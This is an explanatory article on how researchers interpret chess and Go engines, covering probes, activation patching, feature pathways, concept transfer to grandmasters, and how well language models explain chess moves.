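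Probes are kept simple because a powerful one could work out the concept from the piece positions by itself, so its success wouldn't be evidence about the network. A linear probe applied to the board can count pieces, because each piece adds a fixed amount. But it generally can't detect whether a bishop attacks the queen, since that depends on both their squares and on what stands between them. If a linear probe succeeds on the fifth layer and fails on the board, the first five layers must have made the information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues also probed the network before training, to rule out the possibility that a probe would succeed on any large set of numbers.

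### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Early in the million-step training run, probes could read almost nothing of Stockfish's overall score. They began to improve after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 by the tenth layer. Many other concepts became readable at around 32,000 steps. Accuracy typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off, which McGrath and colleagues take to mean that the later layers choose the move or compute something outside their list of concepts. A second training run gave very similar results.

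AlphaZero must have learned these concepts, or something closely correlated with them, through self-play alone. Its play changed at about the same time. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between successive versions before seeing the other results. He judged that the version at 32,000 steps was much better at valuing the pieces than the one at 16,000, and that the next big improvement, by 64,000 steps, was in king safety.

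One of the concepts was whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Probes read this more accurately with each stage of the network, so some information about the opponent's possible moves is available before the tree search begins. Other concepts became harder to read, including Stockfish's measure of threats, which probes read best in an early layer and much less accurately later on. The network may discard that information after using it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

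The probes could barely read some concepts anywhere in the network, including several about pawns. AlphaZero may still have these concepts, because the penalty on weights makes it hard for a probe to read a concept spread over many squares. Even a probe that does well, with an $r^2$ of 0.75, leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained. The worst errors in predicting Stockfish's score included 12 positions that the probe rated too highly for White, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search deals with them, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

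A probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* therefore looks for concepts that people lack. McGrath and colleagues took a first step by splitting each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. One pattern in the third layer matched the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

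### Present but perhaps unused

In human games, castled kings and well-developed pieces tend to occur together, so a probe trained to detect one may be detecting the other. Even if it detects the right concept, its score is only a correlation and does not show that the network uses the concept to choose a move.

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combines probes with a test of behaviour in an AlphaZero-style system that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. One of the concepts is the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can connect the stones by taking the other. The behavioural test uses boards on which a player wins by making this reply and loses otherwise.

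By the end of training, the system could win games using the bridge and all the other helpful patterns that Lovering and colleagues tested. The full system with tree search passed these tests earlier in training than the policy alone, as one would expect if the policy learns from the search's results. But Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a system could pass every test by following one general rule, to block a chain that is about to win. They also did not check whether the system misplays a bridge when its network fails to represent that bridge.

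To show that the network uses a concept, an experimenter has to change the concept and keep everything else the same. This is hard on a chessboard. Moving a pinned queen out of danger, for example, exposes its king to check. McGrath and colleagues suggested changing the network's activity instead, but warned that this could put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output might mean little.

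### Finding Leela's next move but one

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, ran such experiments on Leela's policy network, a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Information moves between squares through 360 attention heads. Each head has a table of 4,096 numbers, one for every pair of squares, that sets how much each square draws on each of the others.

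In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a Black pawn has to take it, and a White rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The network receives only the starting position. If it looks ahead, its activity on h4 should matter for the decision to play the knight to g6. The researchers tested this by activation patching, which swaps in activity from an altered position:

1. They run the network on the original puzzle and record the probability of the right move.
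2. They run it on an altered version in which one small change, such as a missing pawn, makes that move bad, and save all the activity.
3. They run the original puzzle again, but on one square in one layer they substitute the saved activity from the altered version.
4. They measure how far the probability of the right move falls.

A large fall means the replaced activity contained information the network needed. The choice of alteration matters because a poor one would change many things at once. Jenner and colleagues picked alterations that changed Leela's answer but had little effect on a much weaker network, so simple cues were unlikely to explain the difference.

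In the knight puzzle, swapping the activity on h6, the altered square, did the most damage in the early layers. In the middle layers the most damaging square was h4, where the rook will give mate, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight is about to go. The same pattern held on average over 22,500 puzzles. The researchers measured the damage in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, swapping the activity on the square of the third ply lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest drop from any square without a special role averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

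The other causal method switches off part of the network. One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the square of the third ply back to the square of the first. The researchers set the entry for that pair of squares in the head's table to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero had much less effect. The network has about 1.5 million such entries, so the drop was probably not due to general damage.

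They also trained a probe to identify the square of the third ply from the activity on that square and on the square of the first ply. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The probe's accuracy alone shows only a correlation, but it agrees with the results of the swapping and switching-off experiments.

The evidence that Leela represents its own later moves is therefore strong, at least in these puzzles. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those with a fairly forced solution that Leela found and the weaker network did not. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the first two plies landed on the same square, usually because one side sacrificed a piece and the other took it. In the rest, effects were generally weaker, and the single attention entry mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. The experiments followed only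 one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several.

Leela's training encourages look-ahead. This network learned to predict the results of an earlier model's tree searches, and one way to do that is to anticipate the moves those searches would find.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) repeated the experiments on the same network with longer puzzles. Activity on the square of the fifth ply affected the first move in most types of puzzle, and some effects reached the seventh. Probes were less accurate for later plies, and for the seventh their accuracy was low but still above that of probes on a random network.

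Cruz also studied 609 positions in which Leela gave two first moves, A and B, a probability of about one half each. Swapping the activity on the square where B's line would continue two plies later often made the network more likely to choose A. This is what one would expect if the network compares how the two lines continue, so it is partial evidence for a comparison that Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

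The mechanism varies with the position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more when it didn't. Opponents' replies on squares not shared with another move had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, although probes could read them. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces around a king makes h4 important, without first working through the capture on g6. Either way, the activity on h4 helps to produce the move, so it belongs in the causal account. It is still unknown whether the network could do the same in a position unlike any it has learned from.

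A mechanism found in one setting may depend on different layers in another. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. Raising this rating from 700 to 2500, with every weight fixed, shifted the attention heads that mattered for knight forks an average of 0.88 layers deeper. Sandmann and colleagues found that later layers can override look-ahead even when it works normally.

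### Splitting the network into features

Jenner and colleagues knew which squares to examine because they already had the solution to each puzzle. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a move through the whole network without choosing the concepts in advance. They used a newer, larger Leela network that solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles without search. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), it too learned by imitating the visit shares from recorded searches.

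A common view is that single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in representing many unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each part of the network, built from a much larger set of features of which only a few are active at once. In the part of a layer that processes each square separately, the substitute takes the input $\mathbf{x}$ for a square and computes

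$$\mathbf{a} = \text{Top-}K(W_E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_D.$$

The first formula gives every feature a strength, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The second adds up the contributions of those $K$ features to approximate the original output. Each layer has 16,384 features, and $K$ is 30. A similar substitute replaces the attention heads with 16,384 features that each carry one number between squares, so a reader can see where the information on a square came from.

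Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, scored each feature from 1 to 5 on how consistently it responded to the same kind of situation. Features from the square-by-square part averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. Both kinds of feature scored clearly higher than the neurons, but there were only three raters, and a consistent feature can still have the wrong label.

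Lin and colleagues checked some feature labels against written rules. One attention feature seemed to mark squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. When the feature was active, the square was defended this way 99.3% of the time, but the feature was active on only 23.8% of such squares. The label is therefore too broad, and the feature probably represents something more specific.

The substitutes are also imperfect copies. They reproduce more than 60% of the variation in the original output in every layer, but can leave a sizeable part that no feature describes.

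To explain a move, the researchers build what they call a reasoning pathway. They switch off each active feature in turn, by subtracting its contribution from the network's activity, and record the change in the move's probability. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 in their main example. Then they switch off each of these again and measure how the kept features in later layers respond. They link features where the response is strong, which produces a diagram that runs from the board to the move.

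The sets of important features for the two most likely moves in a position overlapped by only 7% on average. Separate groups of features therefore seem to support each candidate move, which fits Cruz's evidence that the network processes alternatives in parallel. One pathway showed a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and others carried this information back to g6.

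### A missed mate in one

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by moving the queen from h3 to take a pawn on h7, where a bishop on d3 protects the queen. Black's rook on f7 can't reach h7 because a Black knight on g7 blocks its path. The network gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%. It gives its highest probability, 35.8%, to taking the knight with a pawn, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7.

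The pathway for the mate includes much of what a player would say to explain it. Three attention features carry the information that the bishop on d3 controls h7. Blocking this link in all three lowered the probability of the mate only modestly, from 28.8% to 23.4%, perhaps because features in other layers have a similar effect. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but this reverses the signal instead of removing it, so it is weaker evidence of the features' normal role.

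The rook feature described above was active on g7 but, correctly, not on h7, because the knight blocks the rook. When the researchers copied its activity onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%. This is good evidence that the network uses the fact that the rook can't defend h7.

The reason for the network's hesitation was less obvious. White also has a pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues first removed it from the board, then put it back and switched off a feature that detects the player's own pawns, only on g2:

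| | Pawn takes g7 | Queen takes h7, mate | Queen takes d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 35.8% | 28.8% | 26.1% |
| Pawn removed from g2 | 0.3% | 91.7% | 0.6% |
| Own-pawn feature off on g2 | 1.2% | 90.6% | 0.3% |

Switching off one feature had almost the same effect as removing the pawn, so the network's representation of this pawn was clearly keeping it from choosing the mate. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and Lin and colleagues found that without the own-pawn feature, a feature related to queen exchanges became 37% weaker. They infer that the network rated its defensive position as stable and favored cautious play over the immediate win.

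The evidence for these later steps is much weaker. Directly reducing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, while switching off the pawn feature raised it by about 62. In another test, copying a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. The effects of separate features need not add up, but how the pawn leads to the wrong preference is still mostly unknown. Excessive caution is a plausible description of the error, but the experiments don't yet establish it as the cause.

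### One evaluation out of many

The missed mate is a mistake by the policy, and the full engine would soon correct it. Under AlphaZero's search formula with $c = 1$, the search begins with the pawn capture. Even if every position below that capture had a value of 0.9, the bonus for the unvisited mate would exceed the capture's score on the 13th visit. The search would then try the mate, which has a value of exactly 1 under the rules. The pathway explains why the search didn't try the mate first, but the engine would play the mate because of the value found on the 13th visit.

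The studies of AlphaZero's and Leela's chess networks leave out this search and examine only a single pass from one position. Explaining a move chosen after 800 evaluations could require a pathway for each evaluation. At 200 features per pathway, that makes 160,000 features, not including a description of how the search combined the results. This is far fewer than the 260 million numbers in a full log, but still more than a person could read.

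The features behind the queen's capture on h7 happen to match the reasons it is mate. For the pawn capture on g7, the pathway gives some of the causes of the network's preference, but the move had no justification that those causes could match, because White had a mate in one.

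## Teaching the machine's concepts to other networks and to grandmasters

Probes and feature labels rely on concepts that people already have, so they tend to miss chess ideas found only in AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such ideas and tested them by teaching them first to a weaker network and then to four of the world's best players. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

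A concept here is a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, a candidate counts as a concept only if another player, human or machine, can learn it from examples and apply it to new positions.

### Comparing better and worse lines

The method starts from AlphaZero's tree search, which prefers one line of play from a position and rates others as worse. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line often has more of something, such as active pieces, and they look for a direction in the network's activity that measures it. Let $\mathbf{z}_t^+$ be the activity of one layer after $t$ plies of the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}_t^-$ the activity after $t$ plies of a worse line. The concept vector $\mathbf{v}$ solves

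$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^+ \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^- \quad\text{for all } t \le T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the lines and $\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries. The better line has to score at least as high as the worse one at every ply, and minimising the sum keeps most entries at zero, as in a probe. The problem is convex, which means that a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so a computer can solve it reliably.

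A vector of zeros would satisfy this constraint, so it needs a margin, such as requiring the better line to score at least 1 higher. Suppose a layer has only three numbers. After one ply, they are 2 higher, 1 higher and 1 lower in the better line than in the worse one. After two plies, they are 2 higher, 1 lower and 1 higher. Only the first number is higher both times, and the smallest vector that meets the margin is (0.5, 0, 0).

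Some plans aim to prevent something, so the researchers also use the constraint with the inequality reversed. They skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between those may be arbitrary. To reduce noise, they add worse lines that branch off from the preferred line after one ply, two plies, and so on. All these lines come from AlphaZero's search, so the method covers the search, which the probing studies left out.

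A few lines of play give far fewer constraints than the 16,384 numbers in a layer, so many vectors will fit one position and mean nothing in any other. Many of the rest will represent things chess players already know.

### Ideas that human games lack

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers compared two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions from its games where the two policies preferred different moves. A 75-point lead means an expected score of about 0.61. Kim (2023), one of the study's co-authors, said in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that both versions were already stronger than any person.

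They also ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in its activity. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the grandmasters' games 7,857. The policy layer showed a similar gap, so they looked for new concepts mainly in these two layers. An extra direction may not be an idea a player could use, so the count is only a rough sign that AlphaZero has learned something people haven't.

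Each concept vector then received a novelty score:

$$\min_{\beta}\Bigl\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Bigr\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Bigl\lVert\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Bigr\rVert^2.$$

Here the $\mathbf{u}_i^{h}$ are $k$ directions from the human games and the $\mathbf{u}_i^{a}$ are $k$ directions from AlphaZero's. Each term is the error left after rebuilding the concept vector as closely as possible from one of these sets. If the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.25 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.05. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried.

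A positive score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it can be tiny and it depends on what people have played. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Lessons for a weaker network

For each concept, the researchers collected prototypes, positions where AlphaZero's preferred line scores higher on the concept vector than a worse line at every ply. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. This version could play chess but apparently lacked the concept.

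The student trained on some of the prototypes to match the teacher's full set of move probabilities. The test measured how often the student and teacher chose the same top move on other prototypes. For comparison, another copy of the student trained the same way on positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games.

The copy that studied prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it did as well on the unseen prototypes as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 more iterations of self-play training, depending on the concept. The requirements for the student and its lessons eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 175 out of every 10,000. Kim adds that Schut checked the remaining concepts by hand to make sure none was silly.

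The copy trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the copy trained on random positions. This suggests that prototypes are partly better training material in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the concept. Training on prototypes of a different concept would have been a stricter comparison. The published curves are for a student network taken after 16,000 training iterations, about when McGrath and colleagues' probes were only beginning to predict Stockfish's overall score. That student probably still had plenty of ordinary chess to learn. But it did learn something general from a few examples, since none of the test positions were among them.

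### Four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess by the user jk_182, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each has held a world championship title, and Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues. The study had three phases:

1. The players solved a set of puzzles, giving a move and a summary of their thinking.
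2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's main line and a few side lines.
3. They solved new puzzles that involved the same concepts.

Each player, identified in the paper only by number, had a different set of puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. The puzzles were assigned to the tests at random. The players never saw a concept's name or description, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

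| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports a gain of 6 points for player 4, which would fit a score of 7 of 16. Together, the players improved from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Their comments were mostly admiring, calling ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One player described a solution as a very nice idea that is hard to spot even after seeing it.

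### Provoking a pawn

In one of the puzzles, White has a bishop to develop on move nine. The grandmaster puts it on e3, following the usual advice to bring out the pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can chase it away with the pawn move h6, and then retreats it to e3. This leads to the grandmaster's position, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a bishop's line to the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for the pawn and a knight and bishop worth six together. White stands better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king exposed, but the same sacrifice loses if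 the pawn is on h7.

This line shows the purpose of the bishop move but does not prove that the move is best, because Black can avoid the sacrifice. jk_182 gives another reason for the move. If White plays bishop to e3 immediately, Black can exchange knights on f3 and prepare to advance the f-pawn, a plan that works less well with the pawn on h6.

jk_182 also doubts that the grandmaster lacked a concept here. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses, but they have to see five moves ahead that the queen sacrifice works, and AlphaZero calculates better than they do. On this view, the puzzles partly measure calculation, which a few examples are unlikely to improve. Schut and colleagues agree that the general idea of provoking a weakness is old. They locate the novelty in how AlphaZero combines it with a queen sacrifice for long-term gain.

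### Did the players learn the concepts?

With so few puzzles, some of the gains could be luck. If a player has a constant one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle, the difference between their scores on two sets of 12 has a standard deviation of 2.3 puzzles, so a gain of two or three is weak evidence of learning by itself. Across the 13 concepts, the players' scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

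The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But in the published counts, scores rose eight times, fell twice and increased by 11 puzzles overall, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. That makes the average gain at most 2.7 times its standard error, not seven times. The players probably did improve, but the evidence is much weaker than reported.

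Even a real improvement might not come from the concepts. The study had no control group of players who saw none of AlphaZero's lines between the two sets of puzzles, or who saw its lines from random positions, as the comparison network did. A player who studies a dozen of these solutions may learn only that the natural move is usually wrong and start looking for stranger ones.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas all the time, so the examples should influence them less in this way than they would weaker players. That is plausible in general, but player 1 began with no correct answers in 12, so a change of approach could have helped a lot. Kim finds the gains remarkable because coaches can spend weeks, months or even years teaching such players one new thing. But if new ideas take that long to learn, a quick improvement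 is also consistent with a change in search habits.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers looked for concepts in positions where two superhuman versions of AlphaZero disagreed. In such puzzles, a move marked wrong may be nearly as good as the solution. The players came to agree with AlphaZero more often, but the study did not test whether they also won more games.

The abstract of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* fairly describes the human study as preliminary and a proof of concept. Schut and colleagues propose a larger study, more time for the players, and lessons in which a player can try a move against AlphaZero and see its reply. Such lessons could help a good deal, because a player who prefers bishop to e3 mainly needs to know what goes wrong with it.

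### A concept without a name

Another puzzle in the study represents the same concept as the bishop move. White plays a quiet queen move to d2 and several moves later sacrifices a pawn on b4, in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who worked on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. In the Lichess discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, however, one reader couldn't find a common theme in the two positions, and asked whether something nobody can put into words is a concept or just a random mixture of information in the network's weights.

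Schut and colleagues concede that the common element isn't obvious. They describe the concept as using the opponent's tactical weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of White's pieces. That description would fit many chess plans. They also compared the concept vector with known concepts and found links to White's space advantage and to recapturing material. They argue that describing a new idea in words makes it resemble old ones, because the words already have meanings, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

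Kim's practical reason for showing only moves is that earlier methods for explaining networks had often failed. One popular kind highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, but it gave almost the same pictures for a trained network as for one with random weights. Showing AlphaZero's lines avoids such errors, but the players have to work out what the examples have in common. Kim reports that there were some concepts that no player learned.

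Teaching can succeed even when the concept has no name. As another reader in the discussion pointed out, players often act on ideas they can't put into words, and the test of teaching is whether they can find the right move in a new position. But a player who can't describe the idea will have trouble passing it on, and nobody can check whether two players have learned the same thing.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

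Professional Go offers a much larger test, though not a controlled experiment. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and strong Go programs became public the following year. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play its famous 37th move in the second game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022). Explaining one move, even correctly, is not enough to teach people to find others like it. Kim says Go players can perhaps account for move 37 in retrospect, over pages of detail, but don't quite know how to generalise it.

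*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examInes 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality of the professional's move is 100 minus the difference between the two estimates in percentage points. If KataGo gives its own move a 54% chance and the professional's move 51%, the professional's move has a quality of 97.

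The quality of play barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The analysis allowed for differences between players, so the rise is not just due to stronger players entering the records. KataGo's evaluations are imperfect and may favour the style of similar programs that people have studied. But KataGo plays far better than any professional, so its evaluations of opening moves are still good evidence.

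Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that made its sequence different from every earlier game in their database. The novelty score is 60 minus that move's number, so a game that first differs on move 10 scores 50. Novelty had been falling as the database grew, because players had to go further into a game to reach something new, but it jumped after 2016.

The new moves also got better, improving by 1.11 points while other moves improved by 0.60. Before AI, a game's first new move was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards it was 0.09 points worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore and that exploring improved their play, but they leave open whether one caused the other.

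### Ideas or memorised moves

Shin and colleagues found evidence that professionals had not simply memorised the programs' moves. When they excluded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Move quality rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games have diverged from all earlier games by move 21. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just made the first move that differed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised line would have ended.

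New moves that differed from KataGo's choice also began to appear earlier in games. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database and dated them just before AI's arrival, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new. The trend toward earlier new moves hardly changed.

These tests make it very unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They are less effective at ruling out memorised fragments. A player can learn a corner sequence from a program and use it in a game where the other corners are different, which makes the whole-board position new. Removing KataGo's top choice still leaves its second choice, which a player may also have seen on the screen. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, and their evidence supports that.

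Human players almost certainly copied the programs to some extent. Brinkmann and colleagues describe earlier work comparing the moves in 300 years of human games with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement had been growing slowly, then rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) describes these programs as now ubiquitous in serious study, for both teaching and reviewing games. A player reviewing a game with one can try different moves and see how the program's estimate changes, much as in the interactive lesson that Schut and colleagues proposed for chess.

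The Go records include a rough control group, which the chess study lacked. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed expert play, describes a separate study by Shin and colleagues of players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may also have left them less time to practise, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes the rise harder to attribute to a general change in professional Go. The review also cites an analysis by Choi and colleagues in which the improvement levelled off at two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

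## Putting the reasons for a move into words

Go professionals who study with a program see better moves but have to work out the reasons themselves. When a chess engine ranks a quiet queen move first, a club player usually needs someone to explain what the move is for.

Chess engines can't put their reasons for a move into words because their training never involves words. Language models are trained on a great deal of chess commentary and imitate it fluently, but many of their statements about a particular position are false. Describing a position requires the correct location of every piece, and describing a plan requires updating the board after each move. Weaker models put pieces on the wrong squares, while stronger ones mostly get the present position right but misplace pieces several moves into a line.

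### Checking commentary claim by claim

Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, measured how often this happens. They asked six language models to explain 325 moves to an intermediate player. Of these moves, 75 came from a classic instructional book, 50 from annotated tournament games, and 200 from positions where a model of human play predicted a mistake. Their method, ACT-Eval, checks each commentary in three steps:

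1. A language model splits the commentary into separate claims, and each claim into statements that a program can check.
2. A second language model, the judge, checks the statements with more than 15 chess tools. These look up the piece on a square, list the squares a piece attacks, play out moves and consult Stockfish. A claim is correct only if all its statements are.
3. The judge compares the commentary with a list of ideas that strong players gave for the same move. Such lists exist for 125 of the positions.

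In one example, a commentary claims that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The tools confirm that the queen moved from b1 to e4, but also show that it doesn't attack b4 and that a pawn on e5 blocks the file. The claim fails because only one of its three statements is true.

The models wrote commentary both with and without access to the chess tools:

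| Model | False statements, no tools | False statements, with tools | Expert ideas covered, no tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Two smaller models, tested only without tools, made false statements 44.1% and 55.5% of the time.

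Without tools, the models were also poor at telling good moves from bad. Of 265 clearly good or bad moves, 41 were bad. GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad, but judging by its published score, only five of them were, while a random selection of 39 would have included about six bad moves. With tools, it called 43 moves bad, including all 41 that were. This mostly shows that the model can repeat Stockfish's verdict, since the tools did not help it cover more of the experts' ideas. The tools did help Claude and DeepSeek cover more, but even the best model missed about four in ten of those ideas.

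Newer models have replaced these, so current error rates may be lower, but ACT-Eval probably misses errors. When four experienced players checked 50 of its verdicts, they agreed with 83–94% of the "incorrect" verdicts but only 14–57% of the "correct" ones. Part of that gap arises because the comparison counted a player's "mostly correct" as incorrect.

A simpler way to grade commentary is to ask a language model for a score out of five, but the grader can miss the same errors as the writer. Hebbar and colleagues tried an earlier grader of this kind on 264 commentaries in which ACT-Eval had found at least half the statements false. The grader gave 39.8% of them a four or five for relevance.

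### A language model that reads Leela's activity

Even accurate commentary is of little use if it recommends a bad move. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen therefore built QUEEN, which chooses a move itself and then explains it (*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026). QUEEN combines a version of Leela's network with SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model.

Leela's internal activity contains far more information than its output, including information about its later moves. The researchers inserted 16 new blocks between the layers of the language model SmolLM3 so that it can draw on Leela's activity for each of the 64 squares whenever it writes a word.

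At first the language model could make nothing of this activity. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained the connection on questions about the board, which a program could write and mark automatically. The questions came in four stages:

1. Where the pieces are now, such as which ones stand on the g-file.
2. What they can do now, such as which ones can give check.
3. Where the pieces will be after a given sequence of up to eight moves.
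4. What they will be able to do then, such as which ones will attack d5.

On new positions, the model correctly answered 99.97% of the questions about piece locations, both for the present board and later ones. It scored 98.97% on possible moves in the present position and 96.07% on those in later positions. The models in the ACT-Eval study often lacked these skills.

Both the connection to Leela and the board questions were necessary. After a first round of training on explanations, the model found an acceptable first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. The figure was 9.7% for a version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activity, and 1.3% for a version that skipped the board questions.

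### Merging the explanations of later positions

QUEEN learned the format of an explanation from about 8,600 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Each gives a best move, the line expected to follow and a discussion in prose. The researchers then improved the explanations in seven rounds, each of which worked like this:

1. The current model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish considers all three mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst.
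2. The model explains each of the three positions that these moves lead to. If one of those explanations recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.
3. Another language model merges the three explanations into one for the original position. It has instructions to add no chess analysis of its own.
4. The merged explanation becomes training data for the next model, unless its main line is worse than the original's.

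Suppose the three later positions are evaluated at −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns from the opponent's point of view. The merged explanation recommends the first move because it leaves the opponent worst off. The reasons for that move come from the explanation of the first position, and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives come from the explanations of the other two.

AlphaZero's policy also learns from the results of looking ahead, but QUEEN's training text includes the lines themselves.

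QUEEN's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, with a drop from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth. Each rating comes from only 32 games against other engines, so its standard error is very roughly 60 to 80 points. The drop may therefore be due to chance, but the overall rise is too large for that. On the same scale, the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on the site Lichess. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201.

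The researchers also used 1,000 tactical puzzles to test the lines that QUEEN gave in support of its moves. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least 10 percentage points.

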